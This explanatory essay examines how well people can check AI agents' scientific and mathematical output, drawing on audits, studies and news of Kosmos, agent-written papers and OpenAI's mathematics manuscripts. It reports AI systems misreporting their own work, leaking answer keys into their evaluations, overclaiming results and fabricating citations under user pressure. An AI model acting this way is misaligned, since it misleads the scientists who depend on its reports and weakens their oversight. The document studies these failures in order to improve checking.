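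An interpretation that an expert refuted may still be true. In a study of mice whose brains were protected from injury by cooling, Kosmos compared the share of polyunsaturated fats in one class of membrane lipid. The share was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the mice kept warm, and Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could help membranes work in the cold. The expert objected that the difference was small and that the untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell between the two groups. The adaptation may exist, but these numbers are too weak to show it. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

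The size of the reports makes inaccurate claims harder for an approver to handle. Each report presents three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, a typical discovery includes about five that aren't. A scientist who can only accept or reject the whole discovery has to accept those five or reject the other 20 along with them.

### Why a link doesn't make a statement true

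Every statement in a Kosmos report links to a published paper or to a notebook, a file that contains the code for an analysis and its output. A reader can see from the links where each statement came from, but the links don't guarantee that it is true. In the audit, the experts had to ignore the links and didn't receive the original code, so they were testing the claims and not the quality of the references.

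One refuted statement reported a very strong negative correlation between two substances in the warm mice. The expert who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that wasn't significant, and concluded that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. A reader who checked the report against the linked notebook could have found the same number in both, because the mistake was in the analysis itself. Another refuted statement correctly said that the compound carnosine binds metal ions, but added that it has a specialised role in cell membranes, for which the expert found little support. A citation could support the claim about metal ions without supporting the one about membranes.

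An agent can also get the numbers right and still draw a conclusion the data can't support. In the cooling study, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to those in the original human analysis. Kosmos also argued that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data can't settle the question.

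Each discovery draws on eight or nine separate agent tasks, and Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about two hours for one data analysis. If all the tasks were data analyses, an expert would need about 17 hours to redo one discovery and 50 to 70 hours to redo a full report. For some discoveries, the team used a quicker check and had its data analysis agent test the claim in five separate runs. This could catch a one-off slip such as the mixed-up mice, but not a mistake that the agent makes consistently. The team also tested some claims on data from other research groups, which is much better evidence.

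### Comparing a finding with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation. They checked whether the genes Kosmos named did better than genes picked at random, which takes a computer little time.

One hypothesis was similar to the biologist's finding. Kosmos had proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. An approver with the same data, from 248 patients, could test this in four steps:

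1. For each patient, average the activity of the 12 genes to get a score.
2. Measure how well the score predicts recurrence. Nusrat and Nusrat used the concordance index, which looks at pairs of patients and gives the share in which the one with the higher predicted risk relapsed first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The 12 genes scored 0.613.
3. Pick 12 other genes at random and calculate their index in the same way. Repeat this 5,000 times.
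4. Count how many of the random sets did at least as well as the original 12 genes. Here it was 83, or 1.66%.

An ordinary significance test had already given a p-value of 0.007, but that test only checks whether the 12 genes are associated with the outcome at all. In a tumour, a great many genes are associated with it, because their activity reflects how fast the cells are dividing. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a 2011 paper by Venet and colleagues, *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. The comparison with random genes tests whether these 12 are more strongly associated with the outcome than other genes.

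They called the result ambiguous because the genes did poorly on a second measure, the hazard ratio. The rate of recurrence was 2.46 times as high for each extra unit of the score, but 37% of the random sets had an effect at least that large. This comparison may be unfair because the average of 12 random genes may differ very little between patients. One unit would then be a very large difference, which would inflate the hazard ratio. Nusrat and Nusrat don't mention adjusting for this. The concordance index deserves more weight because it depends only on how the score ranks the patients.

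The other two hypotheses concerned cells exposed to radiation in the laboratory. One involved two genes, OGT and CDO1, which Nusrat and Nusrat tested separately.

| What Kosmos proposed | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of genes controlled by p53, a tumour suppressor | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
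| OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% |

Nusrat and Nusrat are too firm in counting CDO1 as a success and the p53 hypothesis as false. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. A perfect correlation would therefore occur by chance one time in 12 (about 8%), so no correlation between rankings of four cell lines could have passed the usual 5% threshold. An approver could have seen from the number of cell lines that the data could neither support the hypothesis nor rule it out.

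Kosmos may have found CDO1 by searching all the genes and reporting the best, which raises the same problem as running 20 tests and reporting one. If 0.39% of genes do as well as CDO1, about 78 out of 20,000 would. The same doubt applies to the 12 genes if Kosmos chose them by looking at these patients' outcomes. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos, which they acknowledge as a limitation. New data would be a fairer test of both CDO1 and the 12 genes.

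The biologist should therefore be careful with this method. If her agent picked the gene with the strongest link to survival out of 20,000, that gene will beat random genes simply because it was chosen for having the strongest link. She could instead shuffle the survival times among the patients, rerun the whole search and record how strong the best gene's link is. After doing this a thousand times, she would know how often a search of meaningless data produces a link as strong as the one her agent found. If she shuffled only within each hospital, the test would also account for the difference in equipment, but she would need to know about that difference first.

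### When the graders know the question

An agent can produce accurate statements and still do poor research. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their audit didn't test whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of agents' research more directly. They gave agents the main question from an unpublished paper by human researchers, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Some of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

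The team ran two of these tests with Claude Opus 4.8, giving each agent six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has shifted away from the kind of data it was built for. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

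In the second test, the agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, and none worked. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". In both tests, the agents dropped promising ideas after trying them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.

Neither paper failed because of made-up results. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced every result. A subagent invented or misreported something five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it all five times. If an approver had asked only whether the numbers were real and reproducible, both papers would probably have passed.

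The agents also had AI review their drafts. The reviews contained many of the human graders' objections, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer didn't accept a single draft in about 15 rounds. This doesn't show that it was rigorous, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports, which could easily have reassured an approver.

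Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an agent had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, the graders' objections were specific, and the team saw nearly all of the same failures when it repeated the second test with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the team's summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, which is more time than all but a few scientists could spend deciding whether to approve two papers.

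An ordinary conference review is much less thorough. Only one of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts to have agents write a paper succeeded. That paper explained why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules) can fail. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required first authors to be AI systems, accepted it and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. A human reviewer and two AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, while a third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses. It also passed the organisers' code audit.

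The researchers had done a good deal of checking before any of these reviewers saw the paper. They stopped most of the failed experiments themselves, and they edited the text with the agent twice, the second time to tone down overoptimistic claims about the results. Even so, they weren't always sure what conditions an experiment had run under, because the agent running it would choose its own training settings without consulting the plan. The conference therefore judged the agents' work after people had selected and corrected it. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025.

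### Reading the paper and running the code

When agents work quickly, people who check their results carefully can't keep up. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that, within weeks, produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers who ran them estimate that a full review would take months.

An obvious response is to have agents check one another. The largest test of this ran for 12 weeks in the autumn of 2026, with 936 agents from 35 laboratories on a shared platform. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported the results in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.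 Because agents did most of the checking, the study is better evidence of which methods of checking work than of how well human experts would have done.

In the final week, one laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and referees. The referees read only the text. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also made the same objection to ten of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the problem. The referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. If half of the drafts were sound, a draft that passed this review would have only about a 55% chance of being sound, according to the approval formula.

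An agent acting as guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees often raised real problems, but their ratings didn't reliably show which ones mattered, so someone had to run the code to find out. Several criticisms may concern the same study, so these counts don't show what share of the studies were wrong.

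Sometimes reading the code was enough to find a serious problem. When the referees were unavailable during an outage, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found such a problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

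Running the code is less useful for catching a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers. Agents audited main findings by recalculating them from the saved output, and they reproduced every claim they tested. Yet 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result treated it as proof of no effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by sending a service too many requests and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. That plot could be reproduced perfectly from the data.

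The study also had two Gemini models compare 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, the agents averaged 9.32 out of 10 for matching claims to evidence, and the people averaged 7.23. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the overclaiming in the agents' abstracts. The Gemini models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the study tested failed a basic check with scrambled text. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as the human ones.

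There are other reasons for caution. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, notes that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. All of the experiments ran on computers, where a check can be as simple as running a script. The company behind the platform, alphaXiv, also led the study.

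### Agents that corrected themselves

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and many of those within hours. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" because it thought the mistake should be shared. An agent audited its own study 100 seconds after the journal's editor warned about problems in other submissions. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

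Corrections like these save an approver work, and they suggest that prompting an agent to recheck something specific can be effective. Like the X-ray teams' corrections, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The agents in this laboratory also got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they may have been quicker to withdraw a claim than an agent whose user is hoping for a discovery.

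Many of the agents also ran on the same family of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. If the biologist's agent overlooks the two hospitals, a second agent built on the same model may overlook them too.

### Which rates may be out of date

The oldest results here, from 2025, are Trehan and Chopra's four attempts, the Kosmos audit and the tests with random genes. Newer models may well make fewer coding mistakes, so the 85.5% for data analysis could be too low for a system built today. Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected work by Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Claims went beyond the evidence in all of these studies, including the one from autumn 2026, but the tasks and graders differed too much for the rates to show whether agents are getting better at interpretation. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues expect stronger models to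 reduce many of the coding errors they saw, but they expect people will still be needed to come up with original questions.

Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open problems each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Ten specialists from US national laboratories had set the problems. None of the 135 papers met all of the specialists' requirements, and about 114 failed a check for scientific integrity. The most common failure was describing work that the model hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the model's logs.

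GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without a violation, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Every paper from the other six models, including Opus 4.8, had at least one violation. Opus 4.8 did much worse here than Kirgis and colleagues found, perhaps because they were looking for deliberate misrepresentation, whereas the Carnegie Mellon check counted any false statement about the work.

Astra's lead is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers used Astra to judge the papers, including its own. The human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. If Astra tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, some of the 11 Astra papers judged clean may contain such mistakes.

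## Two cases from mathematics where checking followed the announcement

Mathematicians can sometimes check a result completely, which is rarely possible for a claim about tumours, but this only helps if someone checks it before other people rely on it. Twice within a year, people at OpenAI announced mathematical results from the company's models too early. In October 2025, the solutions they announced weren't new. In October 2026, they announced hundreds of new proofs before anyone knew whether the proofs were correct.

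### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased model had produced most of the work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. Each family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are far fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the 722 as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

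OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget reports that OpenAI didn't release the prompts, but thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction from one: even if a problem was open, "you should resolve it and present a full solution". Such an instruction may encourage a model to keep trying, but could also encourage it to present a failed attempt as a proof.

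The problems the model failed on cast no doubt on a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter a great deal for the unchecked proofs. Suppose the model correctly solves 400 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, and for 1% of the other 3,600 it writes a wrong proof convincing enough to publish. Then 36 of the 436 published proofs are wrong, or 8%. If it does this for 5% of the failures, 180 of 580 are wrong, or 31%. These rates are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve.

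### How much of it Lean had checked

About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. The share may be lower across all the manuscripts, because a family's secondary papers can lack a formalisation even when its main result has one. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, however, reports that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. The representative may have been counting other kinds of checks besides Lean formalisation.

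OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong. But a general warning doesn't help a mathematician decide whether to trust a particular paper.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one was formally verified. Infobae's summary doesn't make clear whether he meant one of the seven or one of the 30. If each of seven papers had a 42% chance of being formalised, one or none would be formalised about 13% of the time, so one in seven wouldn't be surprising. One in 30 would mean that Lean had checked far less of his field than the overall figure suggests.

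Formalisation can be fairly quick. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives the company's figures of 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Other proofs may take much longer, because a formal proof builds on definitions and theorems already written in Lean, and some fields have few of them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries, and that formal proof should supplement existing practice.

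### One sign error and three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, which can invalidate a proof. For example, if an argument works only when some quantity is positive, and the author calculates it as 5 + 8 = 13 when it should be 5 − 8 = −3, the steps that depend on it are no longer justified.

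The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction (a mathematical object built to have certain properties) that two other manuscripts used, so OpenAI withdrew those two as well. A referee who received only one of the dependent papers, and took the construction as given, could have checked every line and found nothing wrong. In June, when hundreds of mathematicians signed a declaration on AI, Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, had warned in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that errors are likely to spread as people build new results on faulty ones.

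The withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Fully formalising the first paper should have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Formalising only a paper that relied on the first might not have exposed it, because Lean could have accepted a proof that assumed the faulty construction.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. If an internal audit found the error, OpenAI could have avoided publishing the three papers by waiting a day or two. If outside experts found it, publishing the papers exposed it.

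OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Retraction Watch quotes the company's description of the changes, which range from repaired proofs and corrected statements to one outdated citation. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That figure includes only problems that someone had found and acted on in the first day, and at least one revision didn't involve the mathematics, so it shouldn't be treated as the error rate.

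Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November. It also cited an article in The Conversation, which reported that OpenAI had corrected other papers with flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The lack of further withdrawals is only mildly reassuring, because experts may need months to read the harder papers.

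Errors of this kind are easy to miss. In March 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt complained about weaker models' attempts at ten research problems, in which a crucial mistake would be buried deep in a tedious calculation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports his estimate that the models together solved perhaps eight of the problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. OpenAI, which took part in the challenge, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, but eight months later it published hundreds of proofs without such review.

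### The argument over publishing first

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's release of the proofs. In September it had said that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them, and mathematicians objected that they couldn't check claims without proofs. After that announcement, withholding the proofs would have left people working on problems that might already be solved. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it aims to enable further progress and promises to fund workshops and conferences where people can work through the major results.

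The correction process is also good, because anyone who relied on an earlier version can find out what was wrong with it. OpenAI records each correction as a new version and keeps the old versions public, and each withdrawn paper has a note explaining the gap in the argument. Some mathematicians were enthusiastic about the results, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the day marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

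Many of the complaints were about volume. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called it overwhelming. One mathematician reading a manuscript a week, a fast pace for research-level work, would need almost 14 years to read all 722. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

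Others found the papers hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a referee. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was more positive about the citations in the papers he looked at.

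Readability matters because an unformalised proof has to be checked by reading it. Lee asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the best-known results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model dismissed the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That is weak evidence against the result, because the model may have dismissed it simply because the claim is astonishing. A reader who isn't a specialist in the field still has no good way to judge the paper.

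Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. This seems right. It would have kept the three withdrawn papers out of the first batch and given mathematicians fewer results to start with, so they could concentrate on what the theorems mean and whether they are new. It would also have delayed the other results, many of which are probably correct.

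### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI did take advice before the release. In September, it approached several mathematicians about forming an external board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that no document restricts what members can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

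AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Under its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a mathematician who fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. The paper assigns extra duties to the laboratory that produced the proof if nobody understands it yet. The table compares the main duties with the October release, as OpenAI and the press described it.

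| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and rewrite each proof as a conventional paper | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost for each result | Gave an average computing cost and ten reasoning summaries, but no model name |
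| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state how far each one has got | Released Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with independent nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |

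AGMAI recommends that each formal proof come with a challenge file, which states the theorem separately so that a program called Comparator can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement. A mathematician can then check that the theorem in this short file matches the paper's claim, and leave the long proof to Lean. If a formalisation relies on results that haven't been formalised, the group wants the laboratory to say so.

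AGMAI also says it would prefer that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other people can't use. But if companies do produce significant results, it wants the results released responsibly and as soon as possible. It doesn't ask companies to hold a proof back until Lean has checked it.

Advising on a release is easy to confuse with vouching for the results. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but according to IBTimes Australia, it hadn't endorsed them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the group's own view that publication started a process and that people would need time to understand the work.

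### Ten problems that weren't open

A year earlier, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, had posted that GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 more. Other researchers at the company repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On Bloom's site, "open" means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed.

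Lean would not have helped here, just as it would not have helped with the Erdős problem that turned out to be an old Olympiad selection question. Checking Weil's claim required asking where the solutions came from. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, was aware of what GPT-5 had done but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working out a proof or locating one in a journal.

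The output itself was useful. The mathematician Terence Tao sees literature searches like this as one of the most immediate uses of AI in his field. Someone who accepted GPT-5's answers as references would have been right.

Novelty can also be a matter of degree. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing open problems. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. The theorems may still be new. But OpenAI had said in its press release that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. That claim is hard to defend if the key ideas were already in recent papers.

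The word "open" may also be ambiguous in the October 2026 release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. An answer to a question nobody had asked may be new and correct, but it doesn't solve a problem that other people had tried and failed to solve.

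Bloom could correct the Erdős claim almost immediately because he knew the problems and the post was about his own site. Few results have a reader like that. If the biologist accepts her agent's survival finding and puts it in a draft, there may be no reader who knows that another group published the same association years ago, and no crowd of specialists looking for the error in her analysis.

These two cases also became news because something went wrong with a large claim by a famous company. Nobody reports on a mathematician who asks a model for a proof, finds a sign error and throws the proof away. OpenAI also hasn't said how many manuscripts its staff rejected before the release, or how many of those were wrong, so we can't use the withdrawals to calculate what share of the wrong manuscripts the approvers caught.

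## Tests of ways to make approval more reliable

Most findings never attract many specialists looking for mistakes, so a lot depends on the approver. Researchers have proposed many ways to help approvers and have tested some of them on members of the public or on clinicians. Hardly anyone has tested them on scientists judging results, and several proposals have not been tested with approvers at all.

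### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people will use an explanation to check an AI system's answer only if checking is much easier than doing the task themselves. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is far quicker than solving one. Without an explanation, people can do the task, which is laborious, or accept the answer, which risks an error.

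*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

A small table showing the result for each hospital would let the biologist check in seconds what might take her an hour to calculate. The agent's paragraph about why the gene might shorten survival doesn't save her that time.

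### Full text, passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested three kinds of help for people checking details that an AI system has extracted from a document, a task that many literature reviews involve. In the study, 162 members of the public judged 15 answers each about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average 30% were wrong, because the researchers had swapped in plausible false answers.

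One group could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
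| Wrong answers rejected (inferred) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (inferred) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow approximately from the rest. If 30% of answers are wrong, subtracting the acceptance rate from the accuracy gives 0.6*d* − 0.3, where *d* is the detection rate. So

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%.

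Because 70% of the answers were right, a person who accepts nearly everything will score well on overall accuracy. The differences in that row could be due to chance, and someone who looked only at it might choose the explanations because they were fastest. Among the answers people accepted, about 89% were right in the full-article group, 91% in the paragraph group and 79% in the explanation group. The explanation group's checking therefore added only about nine points to the original 70%.

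The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. The experiment therefore shows the danger of treating a justification as a check. An agent explaining its own finding is in much the same position as this model. A model that was free to disagree might do less harm.

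For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people given a few paragraphs could be due to chance. A few paragraphs can easily leave out what matters. For example, if the biologist's software searched for text resembling "high activity predicts earlier death", it probably wouldn't return the column of the sample sheet that names the hospital.

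All of these rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Irons and colleagues replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material. The participants also had no stake in the answers, and professionals with a stake might be less willing to accept an explanation.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who commit to a judgment before seeing an AI's answer have something to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this technique, in which people make their own prediction before the system shows its output, to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment a little differently, as requiring people to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, and reports that this significantly reduced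 over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Such designs are called *cognitive forcing*. Stricter versions improved decisions but were less pleasant to use, and too much interruption can lower performance or trust.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most. In the 2026 diagnosis trial, AI advice helped physicians whether they saw it before or after forming their own view.

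Deciding first also doesn't correct a mistake that the person and the agent share, or prevent the false confirmation seen in pathologists. If the biologist already suspects the gene and the agent agrees, she may feel more certain than she should.

The approver would probably do better to commit to a method before seeing the result, by writing down what might produce a false link between a gene and survival and which analyses would rule it out. She knows a good deal about that even if her hunch about the result is wrong. This approach is untested, but it avoids asking her to guess the outcome of an analysis of 20,000 genes.

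### Offering several choices

Software can also offer a person a short list of options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri et al., 2025) describes such a system for tasks that require a series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent scores every available action, and the software uses the scores to build a set of actions for the person to choose from. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how much choice remains. At 1, the set contains every action. At 0, it contains only the highest-scoring action, provided there is little randomness in how the software builds the set. The researchers found that narrowing people's choices improved their decisions.

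This could work well at a plan gate, where the agent might offer the biologist three sensible ways to analyse the data. It is riskier at a result gate. If the only choices are "strong predictor" and "moderate predictor", she can't say that the link comes from the hospitals' equipment. Any list of conclusions should therefore include "the data can't settle this".

Another approach is to list the steps and assumptions of an analysis and let the person edit them. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which this made people better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis. It would suit the biologist, because she could recognise that the assumption "the two hospitals' measurements are comparable" is false.

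### Written conditions for stopping

*Paper Pilot* has eight mandatory gates, from approving a manuscript's scope to releasing it, each with written conditions for stopping the work. A model labels every claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for something missing, and the person responsible for the manuscript confirms the labels. The written conditions are sensible because they give the approver something specific to look for.

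Its developers haven't tested whether approvers catch more errors this way, or how much work the gates create. They did test some of the drafting rules on two OpenAI models. The models had to write about six topics and support each with a citation, but the papers they received covered only four. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25%). GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, fabricated none but wrote confidently about the missing topics without citing anything. With the rules, neither model fabricated a citation, and together they marked 88 of the 90 unsupported topics as gaps.

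A marked gap is much easier for an approver to deal with than an invented citation, as long as the approver doesn't press the agent to fill it. In another test, a simulated user told the models that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o-mini then gave a fabricated or unauthorised citation for 72% of the gaps, and GPT-5.2 for 8%. A scientist in a hurry could easily put the same pressure on an agent.

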